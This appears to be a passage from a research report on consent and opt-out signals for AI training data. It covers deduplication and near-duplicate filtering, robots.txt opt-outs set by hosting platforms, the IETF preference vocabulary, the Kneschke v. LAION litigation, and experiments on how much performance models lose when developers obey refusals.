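Programmers often copy each other's files, so code is a good test of what one person's opt-out can achieve. For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) downloaded 137 million repositories, or project folders, from the code-hosting site GitHub. Only about a tenth of the 51.76 billion files were unique. The curators stored one copy of each unique file and identified it by its hash, a string that changes completely if a single character in the file changes.

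Kocetkov and colleagues included a file in their dataset if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. A file that a developer had published under a restrictive licence would therefore qualify if a stranger copied it into a permissively licensed project. They acknowledged this problem and asked users to report such files.

The dataset's curators let developers search it for their code and request its removal. The effect of a request depends on how the curators carry it out. If they delete only the repositories under the developer's account, an identical file in someone else's permissively licensed repository still qualifies for inclusion. Deleting by hash removes every identical copy, but a version with one edited comment stays.

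Software that finds near-duplicates could also catch an edited copy. Kocetkov and colleagues had already used it to improve training, and found that 38.6% of their permissively licensed files were near-duplicates of others. But removing near-duplicates still leaves at least one file from each group, which may be the copy a stranger uploaded.

Curators could instead look for the original. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) checked the dataset's successor, The Stack v2, against an archive of version histories from nearly all public repositories. For each file, they found the repository that had added it first and compared that repository and its licence with those recorded in the dataset. Some files' origins had been misidentified, which had let in code without a permissive licence. The method gives good evidence of who first published a file on a code host, but that version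 may itself be a copy from elsewhere, and pictures have no comparable public history to check.

### Extending one refusal to near-duplicates

The same near-duplicate software could spread a creator's refusal to copies she doesn't know about. Text makes the arithmetic easiest, so suppose that the illustrator has also published an essay. A filter could work as follows:

1. The illustrator registers the essay, shows that she wrote it, and lists everyone she has allowed to republish it.
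2. The curator splits the essay and every text in the dataset into overlapping five-word sequences and ignores repeats. The essay has 1,000 different sequences.
3. A program runs each text's sequences through, say, 256 scrambling functions and keeps the lowest result from each. These 256 numbers are the text's signature.
4. An index picks out texts whose signatures partly agree with the essay's, so that the curator does not have to compare it with billions of texts.
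5. The curator estimates how similar each candidate is to the essay and marks those above a threshold. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Kocetkov and colleagues set the threshold at 0.85.
6. The curator spares the republications on the illustrator's list, removes the other marked texts and keeps a record so that their posters can object.

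In step 5, the curator has to compare texts with the essay itself. If the curator also removed texts that merely resemble a marked copy, the refusal could spread along a chain to texts that have little in common with the essay.

The table shows how some invented pages would be treated. The last column gives an alternative measure, the share of each page's sequences that come from the essay.

| Page | Jaccard similarity | Share of the page from the essay |
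|---|---|---|
| Repost with a short introduction (100 new sequences) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Repost followed by readers' comments (400 new) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Repost of the first half only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Review that quotes 200 sequences and adds 800 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Forum post that quotes 100 sequences and adds 20 of criticism | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Magazine reprint with the illustrator's permission | 1.00 | 1.00 |
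| Translation | 0 | 0 |

With a Jaccard threshold of 0.85, the filter finds the first repost but misses the repost with comments, the half essay and the translation. The alternative measure easily finds the half essay. But any threshold low enough to catch the repost with comments, which scores 0.71, also removes the forum post, which scores 0.83 and may well be a lawful quotation. The filter can't tell whether a quotation is lawful because that depends on the quotation's purpose, and the filter only counts words.

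No threshold can distinguish the magazine reprint from an unauthorised copy, because their text is identical. The reprint is kept only if the illustrator remembered to list it. Permission might also have come from a publisher that had bought the rights from her, in which case she was not entitled to refuse.

Missed copies hurt the illustrator, while excessive removal hurts critics and licensees who may want models to learn from their pages. Keller warns that preference signals can lead to over-enforcement and discourage lawful uses. Still, removal from a dataset is much milder than removal from the web, since the forum post stays online for people to read. That is a reason to accept some excessive removal, but a filter that regularly drops short criticism would leave models with more information about popular works than about the objections to them.

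### Signed records

A curator could make fewer mistakes if each copy had a reliable record of its history. The Content ARCs proposal by Balan and colleagues builds on C2PA, a standard in which a file's record includes a hash of its content and a cryptographic signature, which make later tampering detectable. If the fan crops the drawing with a program that supports the standard, the new file gets its own record, which can list the original as an ingredient. A curator could follow that link to the illustrator's refusal.

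If a platform strips the record, the curator would retrieve a copy from a registry using a fingerprint or an invisible watermark. Further records would hold licence terms and trigger payments. Balan and colleagues admit that nobody can yet trace a model's outputs to the works that influenced them in datasets of billions of items, so payment based on that influence is still some way off.

A signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer made the drawing. The fan can sign his copy too, and if the illustrator never signed hers, his is the only signed record. Such proposals therefore also need a way to verify identity and ownership, and Balan and colleagues note that few creators use digital identity systems so far. The approach suits new works from people with the right tools much better than it suits the billions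 of files already online.

### Asking at the time of use

In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) propose moving the consent check from the training data to the moment when someone prompts a model. By default, nobody's work would be available. Rights holders who want to allow some uses would enter their conditions in a consent registry and could change or revoke them later.

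In one example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. One software agent picks out the song and the singer from the request, and another looks both up in a registry. Grimes allows users to combine her voice with their own material but not with other people's songs, so the system refuses and suggests a different request. The song also isn't in the registry, which alone would have been enough for a refusal.

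The system checks the name in the request, so the number of reposted copies does not matter. This helps Grimes more than it helps the illustrator, whom few users will ask for by name. A request for "a fox in watercolour" may draw on what the model learned from her drawing, but it triggers no check. Hutiri and colleagues concede that their system cannot obtain consent for generic requests and may favour artists who are already famous. The system also does not undo the training.

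The proposal also has a gap for uploads, because Hutiri and colleagues treat a photo or song that a user supplies as original input, for which consent is implicit. The fan could upload the illustrator's drawing, ask for ten variations and pass the check, unless the system also compared his upload with a registry of fingerprints.

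## Who sets the opt-out signal that a crawler reads

The EU's copyright opt-out rests on the assumption that whoever refuses AI training holds the rights to the work. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive makes an exception to copyright for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns and other information) unless rightholders have "expressly reserved" this use. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models have to detect such reservations and respect them.

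The reservation is usually a line or two in a site's robots.txt file. A crawler can read what those lines forbid but can't tell who wrote them. The illustrator may have written them herself, or the company whose software runs her website may have added them, possibly without her knowledge.

### Opt-outs on five national webs

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, tried to find out who had written websites' AI opt-out signals. In October 2026 he crawled every domain that Common Crawl had recently recorded under the national top-level domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and 3,445,751 sites responded. He counted a site as opting out if, for instance, its robots.txt blocked a named generative AI crawler from the whole site or contained the instruction "ai-train=no". He did not count sites that blocked every crawler, because such a rule does not single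 out AI.

Lawenda then compared the files with one another and with the templates that website companies use. He sorted the opt-outs into four groups:

- *Vendor defaults* match the template of a company that writes the opt-out unless the site owner changes it. The companies are the online shop platforms Shoptet and IdoSell and the German hosting provider PixelX.
- *Vendor options* match a template whose opt-out the owner has to switch on. The network company Cloudflare and the website builder Squarespace offer these.
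- *Shared files* match no template but are identical on at least two sites, which suggests a plugin or a list that people copied.
- *Individual files* are all the rest.

The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Nearly all of the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, a shop platform. Without its template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, close to the German level. The higher Czech and Slovak rates therefore mostly reflect Shoptet's market share rather than unusual wariness of AI.

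The opt-out appeared on 95% of the Polish IdoSell shops and on 60% to 67% of the Shoptet shops in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary. By contrast, at most 2.1% of the sites behind Cloudflare used its ready-made robots.txt, and only 0.19% of live Squarespace sites had switched on the AI setting. These companies have different customers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of defaults alone. But Shoptet's history also suggests that defaults matter. In archived copies of 25 of its shops, the opt-out line appeared on 23 between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which fits a single software release much better than 23 separate decisions. A trial shop opened in November had the refusal already selected.

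Lawenda calls it *delegated consent* when an intermediary, such as a shop platform, sets the consent signal for the people who use its service. The term is a little generous to the platforms, because delegating a decision normally means handing it over knowingly, and a merchant who has never opened the settings page has not done that. Lawenda did not ask site owners whether they knew about the setting, so the merchants who kept it may agree with it, not care, or never have seen it.

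The same goes for sites without an opt-out. If 98% of a company's customers leave the opt-out switch off, that is poor evidence that they welcome AI training.

The study's headline figures are biased because its list of sites comes from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt and so rarely records sites that block its crawler. The list therefore misses many sites that opt out, but it keeps Shoptet's shops, because Shoptet's line does not block Common Crawl. To check the effect, Lawenda drew a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry, the only one of the five that publishes its full list. In that sample, 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Vendor defaults made up only 30% of these opt-outs, and individual files 47%. The figure of 71% for Slovakia is therefore much too high for the Slovak web as a whole. The Czech figure probably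 is too, though nobody can draw the same sample there.

There is also an error in the opposite direction, because many of the "individual" files are unique only in that they contain the site's own address. A language model classed 43% of a sample of them as the output of software. Lawenda also could not see blocking inside a network such as Cloudflare's, because it leaves no trace in the files. The share of refusals that site owners wrote themselves is therefore smaller than the individual files suggest, but the study does not show by how much.

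Even a deliberate opt-out can cover fewer crawlers than the person who set it thinks. Among sites that opted out by naming crawlers, the share that named only a single operator's crawlers ranged from 20% in Poland to 42% in Slovakia. Every other developer remains free to treat those sites as open.

### What artists know and control

People can only set an opt-out if they know it exists. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of those who hadn't said they were likely to use it.

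Of the 38 artists who had heard of the file and had a personal website, 27 had not used it there, most often because they did not know how. Nine had no control over the file's contents. Another five could control their own site but said they also posted on platforms where they could not change anything.

Liu and colleagues recruited through artists' networks and asked participants to pass the survey on, so the sample is probably more worried about AI than artists are in general. Only 136 of the 203 participants called themselves professional artists. Of the 169 who had taken some action against AI, 71% used Glaze, a tool that members of the same research team had helped to develop and that makes images harder for AI to imitate by altering them. The sample's likely worry about AI makes the high demand for opt-outs less surprising. The ignorance of robots.txt is more surprising, because people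 who already use specialist software against AI should know more about opt-outs than other artists do.

The researchers also examined 1,182 websites of artists listed by two American professional associations. More than three quarters of them ran on eight hosting services. Among these, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly, and no artist in the sample had done so. Squarespace let customers refuse AI crawlers with a single button, which 17% of its artists had used. Carbonmade, a portfolio site, refused the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl for every customer. Whether an artist's site refused AI crawlers thus depended more on its hosting company than on her views.

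The 17% on Squarespace is still far above the 0.19% that Lawenda found there. The samples come from different countries and are about two years apart, but the gap is so large that it probably also reflects how much the owners cared. Many Squarespace sites belong to small businesses that want as many people as possible to find them. For the same reason, a default refusal may not suit every shop. Liu and colleagues found a few popular sites that explicitly invited OpenAI's crawler. Some were shops that may have hoped chatbots would send them customers.

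Hosts also change their signals for reasons unrelated to the people whose work they store. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler. Many belonged to companies that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Stack Exchange, whose users write the questions and answers. The host's robots.txt reflected a contract between two companies and contained no information about what any contributor thought of the deal.

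An opt-out signal only works if crawlers obey it, no matter who sets it. Seven AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, obeyed robots.txt on test sites that Liu and colleagues ran from September 2024 to March 2025. ByteDance's crawler fetched the file but ignored it.

### A rule for conflicting signals

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a common vocabulary for these signals. Version 07 of the draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, August 2026), covers two uses of a file, search and the training of generative AI models. The working group has not yet agreed on the draft's contents.

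The draft defines the *declaring party* as the entity that expresses a preference about a file. This party need not have made the file, own it or appear in it. It can allow or disallow each use. A developer who processes the statement gets a value of allowed, disallowed or unknown for each use. If nobody has stated a preference, the value is unknown, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what the developer should do then.

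They also warn developers not to assume where a preference comes from unless the signal explicitly identifies its source. A line in robots.txt implies only that a server sent it. The apparent source may be stating its own wishes, passing on someone else's, or combining several people's. In Lawenda's Shoptet shops, for example, the line comes from the merchant's address, but the platform chose its content.

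Several parties may make statements about the same file. Unless the developer has another way to resolve a conflict, the draft applies this rule to each use:

1. If any statement disallows the use, it is disallowed.
2. Otherwise, if any statement allows the use, it is allowed.
3. Otherwise, the preference is unknown.

Suppose a fan reposts an illustrator's drawing on an image board. The illustrator can state a preference in the file's metadata, and the board can state one in its robots.txt. The table shows the result for a developer who reads both signals.

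| Situation | Illustrator's note in the file | Image board's robots.txt | Result for AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses, the board allows | Disallow | Allow | Disallowed |
| The board strips her note and allows | None | Allow | Allowed |
| The board strips her note and is silent | None | None | Unknown |
| She wants inclusion, the board refuses | Allow | Disallow | Disallowed |

When her note survives, a developer following the rule respects her refusal, even though the drawing is on a site she does not control. If the board strips the note, a developer who follows the rule correctly will go by the board's permission instead, although she has not changed her mind. The same happens if the note survives but the developer's software cannot read that kind of metadata. Keller and Thomson acknowledge that a developer will not know about preferences expressed in a form it does not recognise.

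In the last row, the board overrules a creator who wants models to learn from her work. She can presumably still permit training on the original on her own website, because under the draft a preference applies to a particular file. She could also agree terms with a developer, which would probably override the machine-readable signal, though few developers will negotiate with an individual illustrator over a single drawing.

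The main advantage of letting any refusal prevail is that a developer can apply the rule without knowing who set each signal. A rule that ranked the creator above the host would be fairer, but a developer can't apply it to anonymous signals. A mistaken refusal is also less serious than a mistaken permission, since it deprives the developer of one copy of a drawing, while a mistaken permission puts the drawing into a model from which the developer may be unable to remove it.

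The rule protects the illustrator much less if she has never stated a preference. A single "allow" from the image board is then enough to permit use of her drawing, although the board has no more authority over it than the fan does. The survey of artists suggests that such silence is common and often has nothing to do with indifference.

The rule gives an even stranger result when a platform sets the preference on a creator's behalf. Say the illustrator sells prints through a Shoptet shop and has marked her pictures as open to AI training. The platform's default refuses training, so the result is "disallowed", even though she deliberately gave permission and never chose that setting. She can change the setting if she finds it. A default that allowed training would be worse for a creator who has not stated a preference, because the platform's choice would then count as permission.

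None of this binds developers. The December 2025 draft (Keller and Thomson, 2025) listed reasons that might justify ignoring a preference, such as making material accessible to people with disabilities or detecting harmful uploads. The August version drops these examples and leaves the decision whether to follow a preference entirely outside its scope.

The draft also gives people shown in a picture no way to state their own preferences. Its definition of a declaring party is broad enough to include the passer-by in the party photo, but he controls neither the file nor the social network. The guest who took the photo could refuse on his behalf if she thought of him, and under the combining rule her refusal would be enough. If she marks the photo as open to training, the signal doesn't show that she is speaking only for herself.

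### Whose refusal counted in *Kneschke v. LAION*

A technical rule can treat an opt-out the same way no matter who declares it, but Article 4 requires the reservation to come from the rightholder. A lawsuit by the German photographer Robert Kneschke tested whether a refusal by someone else counts. He had offered a picture through a stock photo agency. In the second half of 2021, while building LAION-5B, LAION downloaded the agency's watermarked preview of the picture to check whether it matched its caption. The agency's terms barred visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on its website. Kneschke sued LAION for copying his photo and relied on those terms.

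LAION replied that the agency had written the reservation and that Kneschke had reserved nothing himself. According to the first judgment in the case, LG Hamburg (2024), LAION also cited an email in which he said he had neither the qualifications nor the money to declare a reservation. Using the email against him is rather harsh, since the artists who could not edit their own robots.txt were in roughly the same position.

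The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 under a separate exception for scientific research, which has no opt-out. The judges did not have to rule on the agency's opt-out, but they commented on it at length. Kneschke had given the agency a licence that it could pass on to customers, so in their view the agency was itself a rightholder and could refuse mining. He could probably rely on that refusal too, because in practice the agency decided who could use his picture and how. The judges were also inclined to accept an opt-out written in ordinary English as machine-readable, since AI systems can now understand it.

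The Higher Regional Court upheld the dismissal in December 2025. According to its press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the agency's reservation counts as Kneschke's because he used the agency to market his pictures. He still lost because German law recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, and the judges held that the agency's terms were not. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the court required a reservation that machines could interpret, not just detect, and Kneschke had not shown that software could do this in the second half of 2021.

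The point about form would affect few other sites. Lawenda estimates that at most 0.092% of sites in any of the five countries he studied have an opt-out in their terms of service. The point about form also depends on national law. The Slovak provision prescribes no form, though courts have to read it in line with the directive. The point about attribution would affect many more sites, because so many refusals come from an intermediary.

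The judges' reasoning depends on the contract between the photographer and his agency. The image board in the illustrator's case has no such contract. The fan could not give it a licence, so the board's refusal is probably not a reservation by a rightholder, even though it would block training under the IETF rule. A developer relying on Article 4 might therefore be free to ignore the board's signal, unless the illustrator has made a valid reservation of her own. The Hamburg judges had no reason to consider whether her reservation still covers a copy from which someone has stripped her note.

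It is less clear whether vendor defaults count as valid reservations. In the 2024 judgment, the judges favoured a broad reading, writing that a reservation can cover every work on a website at once and that whoever makes it does not need to have a particular law in mind. On that view, a merchant's robots.txt could express a valid reservation even if the merchant has never thought about copyright. But the directive requires an express reservation, and it's hard to see what a merchant expresses by leaving a box the platform ticked. Many merchants also show manufacturers' product photos, for which they may hold only a limited licence. Lawenda regards the question as legally open, and the answer would decide the status of most of the opt-outs he found in the Czech Republic.

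The case also leaves open what happens when a photographer wants his pictures in training data and his agency refuses. The Regional Court noted that nobody had argued that Kneschke's contract barred the agency from making a reservation. That suggests a contract could include such a bar, but photographers would have to negotiate it in advance.

Kneschke has appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge said that the court must send any open questions about the directive to the EU Court of Justice, which could considerably delay a final answer. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the decision date. The judges may decide the case without ruling on whose refusal counts. According to the court's announcement, published in English as CEPIC's *German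 Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the appeal judges also found the copying lawful under the research exception, which alone would be enough for LAION to win.

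## What filtering by consent removes and what it costs

*Consent-aware filtering* means removing data from a training set because a signal, licence or request rules out its use. Experiments so far suggest that developers lose very little by filtering text this way. One likely reason is that much of the refused material stays in the dataset as copies collected from other sites.

### How much of the web opts out

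*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of restrictions on training sources. It covered about 14,000 of the web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of text from Common Crawl. Roughly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and 10,000 were chosen at random. The researchers used the Internet Archive's old copies of each site to track changes in its robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

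The study counted text as restricted if its site completely barred the crawler of at least one major AI developer or web archive. The restricted share of tokens (words or parts of words) in the three collections rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, mostly because of news sites, forums and social media.

Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, while robots.txt restricted only about 5%, so a curator who obeys only robots.txt loses far less data than one who also obeys the terms. The experiments on opt-outs described below use robots.txt.

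Sites that mainly host user contributions supplied an estimated 28% of C4's tokens and 40% of RefinedWeb's, though with wide margins of error. For that text, the filter follows the host's decision, regardless of what its writers wanted.

Refusals are still concentrated among large sites. Lawenda reports that 10.6% of the top million sites fully block OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot. He also crawled sites in five countries and found that at most 3.82% opted out in any one country. Among reputable news sites, he reports that 60.0% block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A filter that obeys these signals therefore removes a much larger share of reputable news sites than of misinformation sites.

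### Refusals attached to images

A refusal can appear in more places for an image than for a web page. Lee and colleagues searched CommonPool for copyright notices in captions, in text inside the pictures and in Exif metadata. They also looked for watermarks and read the hosts' terms of service and robots.txt files.

The estimate for copyright notices comes from a 1% subset of CommonPool, limited to images with English captions. About 47.7 million of these images were still online, and 1.22 million had a notice or a filled-in copyright field. Most of the 1.22 million were identified from metadata (1.09 million). Multiplying the total by 100 gives an estimate of about 122 million for the whole dataset.

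This estimate shows how many ownership claims the curators could have found with a fairly simple search. The dataset must contain far more protected images than that, because copyright doesn't depend on a notice. And a photographer who sets her camera to write her name into every file has claimed ownership without saying anything about AI.

Watermarks are more common but harder to find automatically. The researchers labelled 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106, which puts the share in CommonPool at 9% to 13%. Of the four detectors they tried, the one with the best balance of errors caught 63 of the 106 watermarked images and wrongly flagged 61 others. Detectors that worked well on a standard test set did much worse on these images, often because they flagged any text in a picture as a watermark.

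The watermark scores published with LAION-5B were worse still. In a hand-labelled sample, only 34% of the images flagged at the usual threshold had a watermark, and the scores missed about half of the watermarked images. A developer who filtered with these scores would mostly discard images without watermarks.

Two annotators read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from these domains were under terms that prohibit scraping (57.1% under terms that don't mention AI and 3.2% under terms that also prohibit AI use). The 50 domains supplied about 45% of the English-language sample, so the images found to be under such terms make up a little over a quarter of that sample. The 60% figure doesn't apply to CommonPool as a whole.

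Even for those domains the figure is uncertain, because CommonPool leaves out the address of the page where an image appeared. If an illustrator forbids scraping on her website but stores her pictures on Amazon's servers, an auditor finds Amazon's terms instead of hers.

Because ownership is hard to trace, Lee and colleagues also had to treat whoever embedded an image as its owner. A fan's repost of an illustration therefore counts as permitted if the image board allows scraping, even if the illustrator's site forbids it.

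The robots.txt files were clearer, but they have little effect on anyone who uses the finished dataset. Of the images whose host's file named GPTBot, 93% came from hosts that barred it completely. A developer who downloads CommonPool's images does not normally identify as GPTBot, so the rule does not apply to the download. Rules for all crawlers would apply, but only 3.9% of the images under such rules came from hosts that barred crawlers from the whole site.

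### The data compliance gap

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) defines the *data compliance gap* as the difference in performance between a model trained on a full dataset and an otherwise identical model trained on that dataset after removing everything that web crawling opt-outs cover. The gap measures how much worse models would be if developers obeyed robots.txt.

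Researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web text, and filtered out every document whose site, as of January 2025, barred at least one crawler on a list of AI crawlers. The filter removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained two small language models, one on the original collection and one on the filtered version. Each had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

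Over ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the compliant model averaged 42.8. This difference is almost certainly noise. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, where it scored 57.5 and the other model scored 52.2. Guessing scores 50% on that test. Without Winogrande, the compliant model would average 41.1 and the other model 41.4.

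The experiment also tests only mild scarcity. The filtered collection still held about 4.5 trillion tokens, and each model was trained on only around 2% of what was available. Losing 8% of the pool changed the mixture slightly but didn't leave either model short of text. A developer who already uses nearly everything on the web would have less training data after filtering, and the experiment does not measure the effect of that loss.

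The compliant model was, however, noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists, and at spotting false statements written to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that news articles help models spot such statements.

The loss was clearest in medicine, though its size depends on the test and on how long the model trains. In a second experiment, the researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion compliant tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without text from nine medical sites that had opted out. Adding the medical text raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on claims about health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding text from news sites or from mathematics and science sites instead changed these scores by at most 1.1 points. In a much shorter training run, the medical text hardly changed these two scores but made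 a noticeable difference on a wider set of factual questions, and that difference shrank with longer training.

One of the nine sites was BioMed Central, an open-access publisher. Its authors had permitted reuse by releasing their articles under open licences, but the filter removed the articles because of the publisher's robots.txt. Filtering may therefore have caused part of the medical loss without protecting anyone who objected.

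### Copies that survive the filter

Fan and colleagues also checked how much text from three opted-out sites remained after filtering. For each site, they counted the documents that shared a run of 50 consecutive tokens with any document from that site. The percentages are shares of all documents in the collection, before and after filtering.

| Site | Before filtering | After filtering | Relative change |
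|---|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% | −25% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% | −9% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% | −35% |

After adjusting for the smaller size of the filtered collection, about seven in ten documents that shared a passage with *The New York Times* were on sites that had not opted out. The researchers inspected these documents by hand and found that many matches came from republished articles. One personal site, for example, had reposted a *Times* report about a quantum computing laboratory.

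Some matches do not violate a valid refusal. Medical Xpress mostly republishes other organisations' material, such as a press release from Stanford's medical school. Stanford presumably wanted the release to spread, and Medical Xpress had no authority to refuse on its behalf. Many of the Stack Exchange matches were quotations from elsewhere, including Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which is long out of copyright. The researchers did not count the matches in each category, so the table shows how much text survives but not how much of it someone had validly refused.

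Republication could also explain why complying with opt-outs lowered the model's performance so little. Fan and colleagues removed a further 1,158 news publishers from the filtered data, whether or not they had opted out. This removed another 4% of the tokens and left the average score at 42.6. The researchers believe the model could still learn the news from reposts and other sites that covered the same events.

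If they are right, the developer loses little by dropping the newspaper's pages because copies of its articles are still in the dataset. For the same reason, dropping the pages does little to protect the newspaper, since the model still learns from its work even though it refused consent.

A newspaper that refuses to let its articles be used for training has no right to stop others from reporting the same facts, so developers who train a model on another site's report of an election result have not ignored that refusal. They do ignore it if they train on a full copy of the newspaper's article from someone's blog. To find out how much such copies help keep the loss in performance small, researchers would have to train a third model on data with the near-duplicates removed too. If that model did as well as the others, developers could honour refusals far more completely with no further loss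 in performance.

The filter reduced copying slightly. When the researchers prompted the models with the openings of 12,800 *Times* articles, the longest passage the compliant model reproduced exactly was on average 8% shorter than the other model's. The compliant model also scored lower on multiple-choice questions about the articles, at 27.5% against 28.9%, but guessing would score 25%, so neither model did much better than chance. Models this small memorise very little, so they are poorly suited to measuring what a refusal prevents.

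### Applying a new refusal to old crawls

When a site opts out, Common Crawl's earlier copies of it stay in the archive. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe how the developers of Apertus, a family of Swiss language models, applied later opt-outs to earlier crawls. The larger of the two models has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. The filter worked as follows:

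1. The developers ranked domains by how much text they supplied, and selected the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. They downloaded the robots.txt file of every selected site that was still reachable in January 2025.
3. If the file barred at least one crawler on a list of AI crawlers, they removed the site's text from all crawls between 2013 and 2024.
4. If they could not obtain a file, they kept the text.

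The English collection shrank by about 8%, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and the multilingual collection by about 4%, from 47 to 45 trillion.

The third step treats a site's refusal of one company as a refusal of all companies, which resolves any doubt in the site owner's favor. About 82% of the removed English documents came from sites that barred GPTBot, but only 2.4% came from sites that barred Huawei's PanguBot. If each developer looked only for its own crawler's name, the least known companies could use almost all of these documents.

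The first step covers only the top million domains, which are unlikely to include an illustrator's small website, so the developers would probably never have looked up her refusal. The fourth step treats a site that has since gone offline as open, although its owner can no longer state a preference. If a domain has changed hands since 2013, the filter applies the new owner's robots.txt to the previous owner's writing.

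Apertus has a second safeguard that reposting also weakens. During training, the software skips about one token in fifty when it scores the model's predictions, which keeps the model from learning long passages word for word. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether it is skipped, so the software skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a text. In a copy with different line breaks, it skips different tokens, so the model can learn from one copy what it misses in another.

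In a test with 10,672 passages from old books, the developers found 22 that the models could largely reproduce. All were from works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which appear on the web in many slightly different versions. Few living authors are copied that often, but models could also reproduce a widely reposted essay or song lyric.

The project released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). Its training-data summary, Apertus (2026), states that the developers reused the same list of robots.txt files, so a site that first opted out in the spring of 2025 apparently still counts as open more than a year later. Even an updated list would have come too late for material already used to train the earlier version, because Apertus 1.5 continues that version's training, as Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* explains.

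### Larger models and stricter filters

Apertus shows that developers can train a large model while obeying opt-outs, but not how much performance the model loses as a result. Its benchmark scores depend on its design, languages and training budget as well as the filter. To isolate the filter's effect, the developers would have needed a second model of the same size, trained in the same way on unfiltered data. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind using models larger than those of Fan and colleagues. They point out that larger models memorise more readily, so the loss from missing sources could be bigger than the one they found, especially in specialised fields.

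Filtering by licence is much stricter, because it keeps a text only if someone has permitted its reuse. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on openly licensed and public-domain text. The models performed comparably to Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with a similar amount of compute. This suggests that models trained on such text can be useful, but the Llama models date from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show that they match current ones.

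*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) offers a more direct comparison, of models trained in the same way on different datasets, and its results are less favourable. At every scale, two of the three permissively licensed datasets, including the one Kandpal and colleagues built, did worse than every curated dataset with mixed or unspecified licences. The third, MixtureVitae, came close to FineWeb-Edu on average, but mostly because of two tests that reward training on instructions and questions. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu scored 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59. The researchers conclude that the licence alone does not predict performance, since the datasets also differ in mixture, filtering and size. Still, developers who rely only on open licences currently seem to lose more performance than those who only obey robots.txt.

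The two methods can also treat the same text differently. Fan and colleagues removed Stack Exchange, among other sites, because of the robots.txt set by the company that runs it. Kandpal and colleagues included it because its users publish their answers under an open licence. Both groups could reasonably describe their datasets as compliant.

### What a filter by person would need

Robots.txt filters check a site's crawling rules, licence filters check the licence, and watermark detectors and fingerprints check the file. None of them checks what the people shown or described in the material want. If a social network allows crawling and a party photo has no watermark, the photo passes, even if a passer-by in the background would strongly object. Curators rely on these filters partly because getting consent from each person looks impossible. *The German Commons* (2025), which introduced a large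 collection of openly licensed German text, describes getting consent from the original authors as infeasible at web scale. The people those authors wrote about are even harder to reach.

Some developers do filter personal data, but by type of data rather than by person. Apertus replaces email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with neutral markers. If a woman's colleagues discussed her illness in a group chat and one of them posted it on a forum, this filter would leave her name and diagnosis in the text.

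Before a curator could act on her refusal, she would have to register it and prove who she is. Searching the dataset for her name would also find everyone who shares it, and would miss the chat if her friends used a nickname or just wrote "she". For the passer-by, the registry would need a picture of his face, and the curator would have to scan everyone else's face in the dataset to find his. People who refuse because they value their privacy would have to hand over the data they want to protect.

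Errors would also add up quickly. Suppose a million people register and a dataset contains a billion faces. Comparing every person with every face would take a quadrillion comparisons, so even if the software wrongly matched only one pair in a billion, it would produce a million false matches.

Even with perfect recognition, the curator would need a rule for disagreements, such as when one person in a group photo refuses but the others want to stay in. Removing the whole photo lets one person decide for everyone, but masking only that person requires the software to edit the picture. The curator would also need an exception for people's public conduct.

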